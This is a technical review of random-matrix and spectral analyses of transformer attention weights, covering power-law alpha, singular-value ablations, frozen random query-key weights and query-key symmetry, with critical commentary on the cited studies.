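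Shuffling the entries distinguishes the two cases. A matrix of independent Student-t entries would keep its tail, because shuffling independent entries doesn't change their distribution. In the layer from *SETOL*, shuffling destroys the power law and brings the largest squared singular value down to about eight times the original smallest one. The layer's tail therefore came from the arrangement of its weights, though that could just mean that some rows have larger weights than others.

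The link between good training and an alpha between 2 and 4 is harder to derive. It rests on an analogy with physical systems, in which power laws often accompany correlations at many scales. By this analogy, a layer with an alpha near 2 would have captured correlations at many scales, and one with an alpha far above 6 would have captured few. The estimator also works well in a similar range, which Martin and Mahoney put at about 1.5 to 3.5, so a large alpha can mean either that the layer is lightly trained or that its spectrum is not a power law.

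### Does alpha track the quality of models?

*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2021) applied WeightWatcher to hundreds of published models. It used the plain average of alpha over all layers and a "weighted alpha", which multiplies each layer's alpha by the logarithm of that layer's largest squared singular value before averaging. The table shows how much of the variation in test accuracy each measure explains (R²) within four series of image classifiers.

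| Series | Models | Weighted alpha | Log of largest squared singular value alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The ResNet-1K result is the most informative, because almost anything that changes steadily with depth would correlate with accuracy in a series of four to six models. Weighted alpha does clearly better than size alone in ResNet-1K, but slightly worse in VGG and DenseNet.

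Martin and colleagues also summarize regressions for 108 models, but they include only architectures in which the measures rise with test error, as the theory predicts, so the summary leaves out the clearest failures. The summary table reports average R² values near 3.9, although R² cannot exceed 1.

For language models, the best evidence is a comparison of OpenAI's original GPT with GPT-2 small, which has the same number of layers but was trained on more and better text. In GPT, some matrices have an alpha near 4 at every depth, while in others alpha rises towards the output and reaches 12. In GPT-2 small, alpha stays near 3.5 in the first group and below 6 in the second. Plain alpha is therefore lower for the better model, as it should be. Weighted alpha should also be lower for the better model, but it is 9.6 for GPT-2 small and 7.0 for GPT.

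Among the larger GPT-2 models, the pattern reverses, and weighted alpha tracks improvement better than average alpha does. Average alpha barely changes, at 3.82 for GPT-2 medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for XL. Weighted alpha falls by 26% from medium to XL, but so does the average logarithm of the largest squared singular value. Nearly all of the drop in weighted alpha therefore comes from the scale of the weights rather than the shape of the spectrum. GPT-2 also stores each layer's query, key and value weights as one matrix, so these figures don't isolate the query and key weights.

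A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. For *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022), Yang, Theisen and colleagues trained 360 transformers to translate German into English, varying the amount of data, the learning rate, and the width or depth. They compared 28 measures with BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. When they chose the best learning rate and depth for each amount of data, models with heavier tails translated better. When only the amount of data varied, several measures of spectral shape ranked the models in almost the same order as BLEU.

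The decay rate c of an exponential curve, e^(−cx), fitted to the squared singular values, followed BLEU during training better than any other measure, including alpha. The second-best measure came from a power law multiplied by such an exponential. Good predictions therefore don't require a pure power law. However, c depends on the scale of the weights as well as the shape of the spectrum, since doubling every weight multiplies each x by four and divides c by four. Yang and colleagues found that norms, which measure the size of the weights, tended to be larger in better models, so part of the success of c could reflect growing weights. Alpha doesn't have this problem because it ignores scale.

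Yang and colleagues give good evidence that the decay rate from their combined curve tracks translation quality and not just training time. Without dropout, a technique that reduces overfitting, their models began to translate worse after a certain point, and the decay rate followed the decline as well as the earlier rise. A measure that changed steadily with training time would have followed BLEU only while the model improved.

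Large learning rates cause a different failure. When Yang and colleagues included models trained at the two highest rates, the overall trend reversed even though the expected trend held within groups (Simpson's paradox). Poorly tuned models can have heavy tails and low scores. Defenders reply that the theory is meant for well-trained models, but that makes it less useful for judging an unfamiliar model, because one would first have to know that its training went well.

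### Power laws in attention weights

Few studies fit query, key and value weights separately. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does so for three English-to-Chinese translation models with 9.6 to 19.2 million parameters, comparing power-law and exponential fits for each matrix. The value matrix in the first layer of the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, was the only one for which the power law fitted consistently better in all three models. The power law also fitted significantly better for some query matrices in each model, and for one key matrix, at particular points in training.

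This is consistent with the finding that query and key spectra lie further from the Marchenko-Pastur law than value spectra in BERT and Llama. A spectrum can differ greatly from random noise without following a power law, and these translation models are far smaller than BERT and Llama. He and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to watch the value weights. In a single attention layer with fixed query and key weights, the loss is a convex function of the value weights, so they are simpler to train. That could explain why their spectrum changes smoothly, but not why it should have a heavy tail.

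Fitting better than an exponential is only weak evidence for a power law. He et al. also tried a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the values is Gaussian, and it frequently fitted better than the power law. Their examples include query, key and value matrices. They keep the power law because earlier work supports it and because the two distributions are hard to tell apart in small samples. Martin and Mahoney had found that a power law, sometimes with a cutoff at the top, was the best of several candidates in every image-classifier layer they fitted. For attention matrices, the evidence for a long tail is stronger than the evidence for any particular formula describing it.

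He and colleagues use the power-law fit to decide when to stop training. They call a matrix heavy-tailed if its Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from the fitted power law is below 2/√n, where n is the number of values in the tail, and they stop when the distance is furthest below this threshold. The threshold is lenient. For n = 100 it is 0.2, so the largest half of a square noise matrix's spectrum would pass, with a distance of about 0.17.

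In the largest model, the rule stops training at epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass through the data), although the loss falls another 4% by epoch 205. Over nearly the same period, the alpha of the chosen value matrix rises from 2.44 to 3.13, so a smaller alpha doesn't always mean a better model, even within one training run. Alpha does reflect the early part of learning, when it falls from 9.92 after the first epoch to 2.44.

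### Matrix shape and settings for each layer

Because alpha gives one number per matrix, developers can use it to treat layers differently. For example, if a large alpha marks a layer with unused capacity, developers should be able to prune that layer more heavily, removing more of its weights to make the model smaller. But the noise table shows that raw alpha values can mislead. Pure noise in the shape of Llama 3's key matrix has a larger alpha than noise in the shape of its query matrix, so developers following this rule would prune the key weights more heavily even if both matrices were pure noise.

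*Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* addresses this with FARMS, a method that measures the tail on submatrices with the same ratio of rows to columns. Using FARMS to choose settings for each layer gave better results than the uncorrected analysis in image classification, scientific machine learning and language model pruning. This is evidence that relative differences in alpha carry useful information once matrix shape is controlled for.

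Subsampling makes weak patterns harder to detect. Suppose a component of strength θ is spread evenly over a 4096 × 4096 matrix with noise of standard deviation σ. In a 1024 × 1024 submatrix, its strength falls to θ/4, but the critical strength for producing an outlier falls only by half, from 64σ to 32σ. θ must therefore exceed 128σ for the component to stand out in the submatrix. Comparing each matrix with a shuffled copy would control for shape without this loss, but it would not put the alphas of different matrices on a common scale.

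A large alpha in one layer is also weak evidence that the whole model performs poorly. Martin and colleagues examined ResNet20, a small image classifier, before and after compression. The original had two layers with an alpha far above 6 and the compressed version had none, but the original was slightly more accurate, at 91.45% against 91.02%. They interpret the two layers as having spare capacity, which is compatible with good performance.

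Comparing alpha averaged over whole models is safest within a single architecture. In the deepest ResNet that Martin and colleagues plotted, alpha stays near 2 through most layers. In DenseNet models, which add many more connections between layers, it varies erratically and reaches about 8, and they advise caution when comparing such different designs. For a single query or key matrix, alpha describes how slowly the upper end of the spectrum falls off, if the power law fits and enough singular values lie in the tail. It is evidence of learned structure only when it differs from alpha for a shuffled matrix of the same shape. For a whole model, the average can show that a model is poorly trained compared with a closely related one, as with GPT and GPT-2 small, but it does not reliably rank models that are already well trained.

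## Do models depend on the parts that look non-random?

Neither an outlying singular value nor a small alpha shows that a model uses the structure behind it. To test whether it does, researchers delete part of a trained matrix and measure how much worse the model gets, or keep some weights random from the start and see what the model can still learn. Deleting the largest singular values ruins a language model. But deleting values that look like noise can also reduce a model to guessing on some tests, and small transformers can learn many tasks with query and key weights that stay random.

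### What deleting a singular value does

Each singular value s of a weight matrix has an input direction a and an output direction b, both of length 1. For a token vector x, the matrix's output is a sum of terms s(x·a)b, one for each singular value, and setting s to zero removes one term. Because the output directions are at right angles to each other, deleting several singular values changes the output by an average squared length of

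sum over the deleted values of s² · average of (x·a)².

If token vectors were equally large in every direction, this change would depend only on the sum of the squares of the deleted values. So a fair comparison of two deletions should match that sum, not just the number of values deleted.

Real token vectors are much larger in some directions than in others, so a small singular value can matter more than a large one. For example, the term has length 5 when s is 0.1 and x·a is 50, but only length 2 when s is 2 and x·a is 1.

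### Deleting large singular values

In their main test, Dewage and colleagues took the query, key, value and attention-output matrices in every attention layer of Mistral 7B and set all the singular values above their noise threshold to zero. In three Llama models, they instead deleted randomly chosen singular values below the threshold, basing the number on how many lay above it.

They then ran three multiple-choice benchmarks. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a short description, MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and PIQA tests practical common sense. Guessing scores about 25% on HellaSwag and MMLU and 50% on PIQA. The shares of the sum of squares for the below-threshold deletions are estimates based on the paper's average energy ratios.

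| Model and matrices | Singular values set to zero | Share of the sum of squares | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, all four | 112,458 above the threshold | 44% to 88% | 81.4 → 25.6 | 62.7 → 26.9 | 82.3 → 50.8 |
| LLaMA 1 7B, all four | 139,423 below | 5% to 8% | 76.1 → 75.4 | 35.2 → 29.2 | 79.3 → 79.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, all four | 139,754 below | 5% to 8% | 76.0 → 73.7 | 45.8 → 35.8 | 79.0 → 77.3 |
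| Llama 2 7B, all four | 186,273 below | 7% to 11% | 76.0 → 71.0 | 45.8 → 32.9 | 79.0 → 75.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, attention output | 47,676 below | 8% | 82.1 → 78.9 | 66.0 → 60.6 | 81.2 → 79.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, value | 7,013 below | 15% | 82.1 → 64.9 | 66.0 → 25.4 | 81.2 → 77.9 |

Mistral clearly can't work without its large singular values, but this doesn't show that it depends on the learned part of the spectrum. The threshold is so low that matrices of pure noise, with the same sizes, would have about 91,000 singular values above it. The deletion also removed 88% of the sum of squares from the query matrices, and losing that much would probably ruin the model whatever the deleted part contained.

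The below-threshold deletions are a weak control because they match only the number of values. In LLaMA 1, they removed 5% to 8% of the sum of squares, so we would expect them to do much less harm than deleting the large values. The comparison also mixes models, because Dewage and colleagues deleted the large values only in Mistral and the small ones only in the Llama models. A better test would use one model and delete just enough of the largest values to match the sum of squares of the deleted small values.

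Even these mild deletions removed more than half of LLaMA 1's advantage over guessing on MMLU, where it began only 10 points above chance and lost 6. On HellaSwag, it lost just over 1% of its advantage. Dewage and colleagues suggest that tests of knowledge rely on information spread more widely over the spectrum.

The spectra of Llama 3's value matrices are closer to random than those of its query and key matrices. Yet deleting about a fifth of the value matrices' singular values, all from the random-looking part, reduced the model's MMLU score to chance. This deletion removed about twice the share of the sum of squared singular values that the attention-output deletion did, but lowered the score by 7.5 times as many points. One possible reason is that four query heads share each value head, so a deletion in one value head affects four query heads.

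The model still scored 64.9% on HellaSwag and 77.9% on PIQA, so it had not lost all its abilities. MMLU usually requires a model to choose the letter of the right option, while HellaSwag and PIQA usually compare the probabilities of the options' full text. A model that could no longer connect letters with options would score at chance on MMLU even if it could still identify the right answers from their text. Scores across MMLU's subject groups ranged only from 24.6% to 26.5%, which fits this explanation as well as it fits a general loss of knowledge. Dewage and colleagues did not average over several random selections, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

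### Deleting large entries

In Llama 3 8B, Dewage and colleagues also deleted every entry beyond 4σ from one type of matrix at a time.

| Weights | Entries set to zero | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA | MMLU points lost per 100,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 883,337 | 82.1 → 75.7 | 66.0 → 48.8 | 81.2 → 79.2 | 1.9 |
| Key | 234,239 | 82.1 → 72.8 | 66.0 → 44.2 | 81.2 → 77.0 | 9.3 |
| Value | 98,866 | 82.1 → 79.3 | 66.0 → 61.2 | 81.2 → 79.9 | 4.9 |

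Fewer than two in a thousand query weights lie beyond 4σ, but deleting them lowered the MMLU score by 17 points. Deleting the large key weights lowered it even more. Dewage and colleagues conclude that keys matter most, then queries, with values far behind. That ranking matches the total losses, but per deleted entry, the value weights matter more than the query weights on all three benchmarks.

The ranking may partly reflect head sharing, because in Llama 3 four query heads use each key or value weight, while only one uses each query weight. Dividing the key and value losses per entry by four gives 2.3 points for keys and 1.2 for values, compared with 1.9 for queries, so sharing could account for most of the keys' lead.

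This experiment had no control. Each entry beyond 4σ contributes at least 16 times as much to the sum of squares as the average entry, so deleting the large query weights removes at least 2.6% of that sum. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen weights would remove about 0.16%. The large entries also form bands along rows and columns, so deleting them may weaken particular heads or cut off particular parts of the token vector. A useful control would delete ordinary entries from other rows and columns until it had removed the same sum of squares.

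### Small singular values

Staats and colleagues tested the whole spectrum. They fine-tuned BERT (trained the finished model further on a narrower task) to answer the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, and it averaged 73.6% accuracy over five runs. They then sorted each matrix's singular values into ten groups by size and deleted one group at a time from all matrices of one type. Always answering "yes" would score about 62%, so even complete failure would lower accuracy by only about 12 points.

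For every type of matrix, deleting the largest tenth of the singular values did the most harm. In the first matrix of each feed-forward layer, deleting the smallest tenth also caused a large drop. This fits the earlier finding that the singular vectors for the smallest values overlap strongly with large inputs, which can make up for a small singular value.

The key matrices are a counterexample. The vectors for their smallest singular values are also non-random, but deleting those singular values did not significantly affect performance on BoolQ. It did affect performance on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A non-random part of the spectrum can therefore be useful for some tasks but not others, so a single benchmark cannot show that it is unused.

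In the published version, Staats and colleagues report that deleting the singular values that deviate from random-matrix predictions raises a language model's perplexity far more than deleting values from the bulk. This supports using random-matrix tests to find important parts of a matrix, but the experiment again only compares directions, so it doesn't prove that the bulk is useless.

Small singular values mattered much more after fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues deleted each tenth of the singular values, ranked by size, from all of BERT's matrices at once, except the embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens). Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning kept the final accuracy within the variation between runs, but deleting it after fine-tuning caused a significant drop. According to the published version, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten after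 fine-tuning.

They infer that the effects of fine-tuning are stored mainly in the small singular values and their vectors. This would explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether deleting small values harms a model, since some had fine-tuned their models first and others had not. They also speculate that such deletions could undo alignment, the training that makes a model follow its developers' intentions, but did not test this.

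A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that fine-tuning can repair the damage if the singular values are removed beforehand, but not if they are removed afterwards. Measuring the accuracy drop in a pretrained model with no further training would help to separate repair from storage. Some evidence does favour storage. In the matrices that Staats and colleagues examined, fine-tuning hardly changed the singular values, and it slightly changed the vectors that belong to the small and intermediate ones.

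### Random layers that a network needs

The clearest evidence that random weights can be indispensable comes from untrained layers. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally and reached 53.5% accuracy. The other kept its random starting weights in the first two layers and reached 46%.

They then deleted singular values that made up 80% of the total in the first two layers. The normal network still scored 50%, while the network with random layers fell to chance. The normal network's first layers had concentrated the useful information in a few strong directions. A random layer spreads that information about equally over all directions, and the later layers learn to rely on the details.

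A related experiment gave a similar result without frozen weights. Staats and colleagues kept a network's matrices close to their initial values by scaling its output, as Thamm and colleagues had done. This network reached 44%, compared with 53% for a normally trained one. Deleting the smallest fifth of the singular values hardly affected the normally trained network but significantly harmed the one kept near its initial weights.

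A matrix can match the Marchenko-Pastur law exactly and still be essential, because the rest of the network has adapted to that particular random matrix. Developers who want to shrink a model therefore can't safely delete everything inside the Marchenko-Pastur edges. Staats and colleagues found that deleting larger portions of the random-looking spectrum significantly degraded BERT.

### Training with random query and key weights

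Dong and colleagues applied the same idea to attention. Frozen-QK, their transformer with frozen random query and key weights, almost matched an ordinary transformer at looking up a symbol's partner. MixiT, which uses a fixed random attention matrix, failed at this task. The table gives their results on other tasks, with losses in nats per token (lower is better).

| Task | Ordinary transformer | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
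|---|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of up to 16 lookups | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether parentheses balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Classifying Yelp reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Memorizing 262,144 random associations | 100% | 69% | 67% |
| Loss on Wikipedia articles | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Loss on educational web pages | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

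Addition, balanced parentheses and review classification don't require learned attention. Chains of lookups do require attention that depends on the text, but the query and key weights can be random. To test memorization, Dong and colleagues used a small model whose capacity was nearly filled by the associations. Freezing W_Q and W_K removed only 8% of its trainable parameters but lowered accuracy by 31 points, so learned query and key weights contribute to storing facts as well as to finding them. Freezing the feed-forward layers lowered accuracy more, to 19%.

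In language modelling, freezing the query and key weights (Frozen-QK) raises the loss by 0.29 nats on Wikipedia and 0.11 on web pages, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by 25% and 10%. MixiT's losses are 0.95 and 1.03 nats higher than the ordinary transformer's. Frozen-QK therefore closes 69% of the gap between the two on Wikipedia and 89% on web pages. These shares are approximate because MixiT also has to use a different position encoding.

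Frozen-QK succeeds because training can still change the token vectors. With d_h = 64, a random head's W_QK has 64 fixed pairs of directions a and b. To make token i attend to token j, the network can learn to add a component along a to token i's vector and a component along b to token j's.

Dong and colleagues found that Frozen-QK forms induction heads in this way. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, which lets the model continue a repeated pattern. They also proved that a single attention and feed-forward layer with frozen random query and key weights can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on current and earlier tokens. The proof doesn't limit the number of heads, so it gives little information about what a model of practical size can do.

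The experiments were small, using language models with 8 or 12 layers that processed texts of 256 tokens. In the lookup task, Frozen-QK's accuracy fell faster than an ordinary transformer's as the list grew longer. Learned query and key weights may therefore matter more in large models with long texts.

These results are compatible with Mistral's collapse. Frozen-QK's other weights adapted to random query and key weights throughout training, whereas Mistral's other weights adapted to the trained query and key weights that Dewage and colleagues then damaged. A model can depend completely on its learned query and key weights even if it could have learned to do nearly as well without them.

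### Transformers that are random almost throughout

Zhong and Andreas froze much more of the model in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024). They left all the attention and feed-forward weights at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings and the final layer that turns vectors into predictions.

With two layers and token vectors of 1,024 numbers, such models scored 100% on addition with remainders, ten-digit addition, lookup and balanced parentheses. With vectors of 16 numbers, they scored 1.3% on addition with remainders, while a fully trained model of the same size scored 97.2%. A wide random network contains many possible computations, and training the embeddings moves the token vectors into the few directions where the network already performs a suitable one. Zhong and Andreas call this "subspace selection".

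The method works poorly when a task needs many directions at once. A random model of width 128 memorized 4.5% of random associations, compared with 80.5% for a fully trained one. On simple children's stories, a random model of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for a fully trained one. The random model did about as well as a fully trained model of width 32, despite having about 14 times as many trainable parameters. Dong and colleagues later found that random transformers scored 100% on ten-digit addition with 2 layers but about 23% with 8 or 16, because the vectors of different tokens became too similar.

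W_Q and W_K in these models are still exactly as the random-number generator made them, so every test of them would find only noise. Yet some of the models' attention patterns resemble induction heads. Zhong and Andreas warn that studying weight matrices without looking at how the model behaves on real data may be a fundamentally limited way to understand what the model has learned.

### Structure without a function

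A weight that is too large to be noise may still do nothing useful, because training can leave large weights as by-products of something else. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) measures this in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. It examines "virtual weights", which give the direct effect of one interpretable unit, such as a token, on another. Each is the product of the matrices that connect the two units. The virtual weights for queries and keys combine W_QK with the vectors of tokens and positions.

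The model splits some words into fragments, one of which is "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the predictions favours "utions" as the next fragment, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It persists because other parts of the model nearly always outweigh it.

Such weights arise because the model can't set each connection separately. About 21 million virtual weights connect its 5,120 input units (4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions) directly to its 4,096 possible predictions, but these connections all pass through vectors of only 256 numbers, so strengthening one useful connection also changes many others.

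To separate useful virtual weights from by-products, the study estimates how much each one affects the model's output on real text. For a sample, it also measures whether deleting the weight raises or lowers the loss. Helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. Deleting the 70% with the least effect on the output raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, while deleting the smallest 70% raised it far more. Query-key virtual weights generally had less effect than those that act directly on the predictions, but their size was a similarly poor guide to their usefulness.

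The study shows why a statistical outlier in W_Q or W_K needs a further test, but it covers one tiny model and doesn't compare its weights with a null model, so it can't show how often such an outlier is a by-product. Estimating the effects of the virtual weights required about 537 million tokens of text, and tests on weights alone are meant to avoid needing that kind of data.

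## What structure links query and key weights to each other?

If a head's W_K is an exact copy of a random W_Q, each matrix passes every test of randomness when tested alone. The link between them is visible only in the query-key product, W_QK = W_QW_Kᵀ.

### Two copies of one random matrix

Each entry of W_QK is the dot product of a row of W_Q and a row of W_K. In GPT-2 small, these rows have 64 entries, with standard deviation σ. If the two matrices are identical, a diagonal entry of W_QK is a sum of 64 squares and averages 64σ². An off-diagonal entry is a sum of 64 products of independent numbers, so it averages zero and has a standard deviation of √64·σ², or 8σ². A typical diagonal entry is therefore eight off-diagonal standard deviations above zero. The diagonal makes up 0.13% of the matrix but accounts for about 8% of the sum of its squared entries.

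Weaker links can be detected from the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. If entries in the same position of W_Q and W_K have a correlation of r, each diagonal entry averages only 64rσ², but the trace averages 49,152rσ². The trace has a standard deviation of 222σ² for independent matrices, so a correlation of 0.02 puts it more than four standard deviations from zero. Changes to W_Q and W_K that leave every score unchanged also leave the trace unchanged, although they can change most statistics of the separate matrices.

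The trace misses some links. If W_K is a copy of W_Q with its rows in a random order, the trace is close to zero. The singular values of W_QK would still reveal this link, because reordering the rows doesn't change them.

### What a random product looks like

The table compares the product of two independent Gaussian matrices with the product of two copies of the same one, for one GPT-2 small head. The ranges of singular values come from random matrix theory for large matrices.

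| Property of W_QK | W_Q and W_K independent | W_K a copy of W_Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average diagonal entry | 0 | 64σ² |
| Standard deviation of off-diagonal entries | 8σ² | 8σ² |
| Trace | 0, give or take 222σ² | about 49,000σ² |
| Nonzero singular values | 64, from 472σ² to 1,096σ² | 64, from 389σ² to 1,275σ² |

The Marchenko-Pastur law would be badly misleading here. For a 768 × 768 matrix of independent entries with standard deviation 8σ², its upper edge is 443σ². All 64 nonzero singular values of a random product lie above that, so a test based on it would count 64 outliers in an untrained head. The correct range can be simulated without decomposing the full product, because the squares of the nonzero singular values are the eigenvalues of the 64 × 64 matrix W_QᵀW_Q·W_KᵀW_K.

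Even when W_Q and W_K are random, the entries of their product depart from a Gaussian in the tails, although *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads* attributes any such departure to learning. Each entry is a sum of 64 products, which puts about 73 entries per head beyond four standard deviations, compared with 37 for a Gaussian. The largest entry is typically about 5.2 standard deviations instead of 4.9. Entries in the same row also share a row of W_Q, so large entries tend to occur together even without training.

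A departure from this null model doesn't prove that W_Q and W_K are linked, because an outlier in W_Q alone can produce one in the product. A stricter control would keep both matrices and insert a random rotation R between them, giving W_QRW_Kᵀ. This preserves each matrix's singular values and the token directions it responds to, but breaks any match between W_Q and W_K.

### Diagonals in trained models

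Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, plotted W_QK for a small vision transformer, which treats patches of an image as tokens. After training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, many heads had a clearly positive diagonal, though it tended to be weaker in later layers. They suggest that W_Q and W_K may be roughly the same random matrix. The diagonals were less prominent when they trained the same kind of model on the much smaller CIFAR-10 dataset.

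They then built the pattern into untrained models by setting W_QK to approximately 0.7 times the identity matrix plus random noise. They also gave the product of the value and output weights a negative diagonal, as in trained models. With the same position encoding, these changes raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.4% to 91.4%. This was at least as good as starting from the ImageNet model's attention weights and position encoding, which gave 91.2%. The full gain required both changes. Making only one gave 87.2% or 89.2%, but the paper's text and table disagree about which change gave which result.

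The evidence for language models is more mixed. Trockman and Kolter found a less clear pattern in GPT-2, where the diagonal of W_QK is often negative. Their initialization helped only a little on language, lowering perplexity on the WikiText-103 benchmark from 28.9 to 28.2.

A negative diagonal might also help explain why W_QK has a longer negative than positive tail in some heads of GPT-2's first layer. *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads* reports this asymmetry and interprets it as learned inhibition. But a negative entry off the diagonal doesn't necessarily lower the attention score, because the score multiplies it by two numbers from the token vectors, and either can be negative. When a token attends to itself, each diagonal entry multiplies a square, so a negative one always lowers the score. Each head has 768 diagonal entries, so a strongly negative diagonal could account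 for much of the tail, but the post doesn't separate the diagonal from the rest.

In *What Can a Single Attention Layer Learn?*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2023) plotted part of the query-key product in four layers of BERT-base and found that it was often closer to the identity than to a matrix with mean zero. They plotted absolute values, so the plots don't show whether the diagonal is positive. They also proved that adding the identity to random query-key weights lets an attention layer learn certain comparisons between tokens from fewer examples. In their simulations, adding the identity helped on a comparison task but hurt on two tasks that depended on each token separately.

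### The spectra of individual heads

*Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a sequel to the earlier blog post, compares the singular values of W_QK with those of simulated random products. The spectra vary widely among heads in the same model, even within one layer. In GPT-2 small, head 6 of layer 7 follows the random spectrum closely, while head 0 of layer 1 has a few singular values far above the rest. The largest values occur in the earliest layers. One could sort heads by the shape of their spectra without running the model, but according to the post, a spectrum alone can't identify what a head does.

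Comparing models requires a measure that ignores scale. The query and key weights of Mistral 7B are 5 to 10 times smaller than those of Llama 3.1 8B, which would make W_QK 25 to 100 times smaller. The earlier post suggests that the two models divide their scores by different constants. Mistral may also have larger learned gains on its token vectors, which would make up for the smaller weights.

The sequel uses the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions contribute substantially to W_QK. For squared singular values λ, it is (Σλ)²/Σλ². Dividing by the head width d_h gives 1 if W_QK has d_h equal nonzero singular values, and 1/d_h if it has only one. Most heads in GPT-2 small have ratios close to the random prediction of about 0.86. Larger models have lower ratios, so fewer directions contribute substantially to each head.

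The shape of the matrices can't explain this trend. For a random product, the expected ratio is approximately

1/(1 + 2d_h/d),

where d is the width of the model. Among the Pythia models, it rises from 0.80 for the smallest to 0.95 for the largest. The trained ratios move the other way, so the departure from randomness grows faster with size than the raw numbers suggest.

The ratio of the largest squared singular value to the smallest nonzero one is less consistent. It is about 4 in most GPT-2 small heads and about 5 for a random product, so the singular values in these heads would be slightly more even than random ones. The ratio is far larger in GPT-2 medium and some Pythia models. In the most extreme heads it reaches millions, which means that some directions contribute almost nothing. The post's details need checking, because it is marked as unfinished and places one trend in GPT-2 at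 layer 18, although GPT-2 small has 12 layers.

### Symmetric and directional products

Any W_QK splits into a symmetric part, (W_QK + W_QKᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, (W_QK − W_QKᵀ)/2. The symmetric part contributes equally to token i's score for token j and to j's score for i, while the antisymmetric part contributes opposite amounts to the two scores. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) uses this split to study which part leads models to describe things that are not in an image.

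Saponati, Sager and colleagues measured the balance in dozens of pretrained models in *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025). Their symmetry score is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for an antisymmetric one and about 0 for a random one. (The printed formula has an extra factor of 2 that conflicts with this range.) Their directionality score compares unusually long rows with unusually long columns, and is negative when columns dominate. A long column means one entry of the attended token's vector strongly affects the attention scores. The table gives each model's median over its layers.

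| Model | Trained to predict | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | hidden words | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-large | hidden words | 0.47 | −0.06 |
| ModernBERT-base | hidden words | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| BERT-tiny | hidden words | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| GPT-2 small | next token | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B | next token | 0.12 | −0.26 |
| Mistral 7B | next token | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | next token | 0.03 | −0.17 |

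Models that predict hidden words from the text on both sides have much more symmetric query-key products. If the scores follow the stated range, the symmetric part accounts for about 76% of the sum of squared entries in BERT-base, compared with 50% in a random matrix. Saponati and colleagues also trained transformers of the same design on both tasks, and the ones that predicted hidden words again had more symmetric products.

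A symmetry score near zero is harder to interpret, because random weights would also score near zero. The lowest scores belong to models with grouped-query attention, such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3. Llama 2 7B and 13B, in which every query head has its own key head, score 0.12 and 0.17. A shared key head can't closely match several different query heads, so sharing may reduce symmetry. RoPE also makes the scores harder to interpret, because in models that use it, W_QK gives the attention score only for two vectors at the same position.

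The evidence on directionality is weaker. BERT-tiny has more dominant columns than any of the next-token models in the table, and the largest Llama model scores close to some small BERT models. The paper also lists four Llama models twice with different scores, such as −0.65 and 0.01 for Llama 3 8B. Where columns do dominate, the learned gains can't be the reason, because query and key weights share them. Making up for a small gain would lengthen a row and the matching column together.

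Saponati and colleagues attribute both patterns to how training changes W_QK. When token j helps predict token i, the update is proportional to β_ij·xᵢᵀxⱼ, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the token vectors and the number β_ij depends on the prediction error. If each token helps predict the other, and β_ij is close to β_ji, which is an assumption, the two updates add up to a nearly symmetric matrix. BERT's usual training hides 15% of the tokens, so only about 15% of the updates have a matching update in the opposite direction. It isn't clear that so few could produce a score of 0.51.

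In next-token prediction, tokens that tend to come early in a text help predict other tokens more often than other tokens help predict them. According to Saponati and colleagues, this makes columns more uneven than rows. Their proof assumes that most types of token tend to come early.

They also tested starting training with symmetry, by setting W_K equal to a random W_Q. A 4-layer model trained on Wikipedia to predict hidden words reached the ordinary model's final loss in 73% fewer passes through the data. The reduction was 20% for a 12-layer model, and there was none on a smaller dataset of online comments. Symmetry declined during training but stayed higher than in models whose W_Q and W_K started out independent.

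### How training links the two matrices

W_Q and W_K start out independent, but the gradient of each depends on the other. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W_QK, the gradient of W_Q is GW_K and the gradient of W_K is GᵀW_Q. With very small steps of plain gradient descent, W_QᵀW_Q and W_KᵀW_K therefore change by the same amount. Weight decay shrinks their initial difference, so the columns of W_Q gradually come to have the same lengths, and the same angles between them, as the columns of W_K.

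With RoPE, the argument applies only to the combined length of each pair of columns that rotate together. This fits Ding's finding that query and key weights share a pattern of scales tied to rotation speed. But most language models are trained with optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight, so the equality doesn't hold exactly for them.

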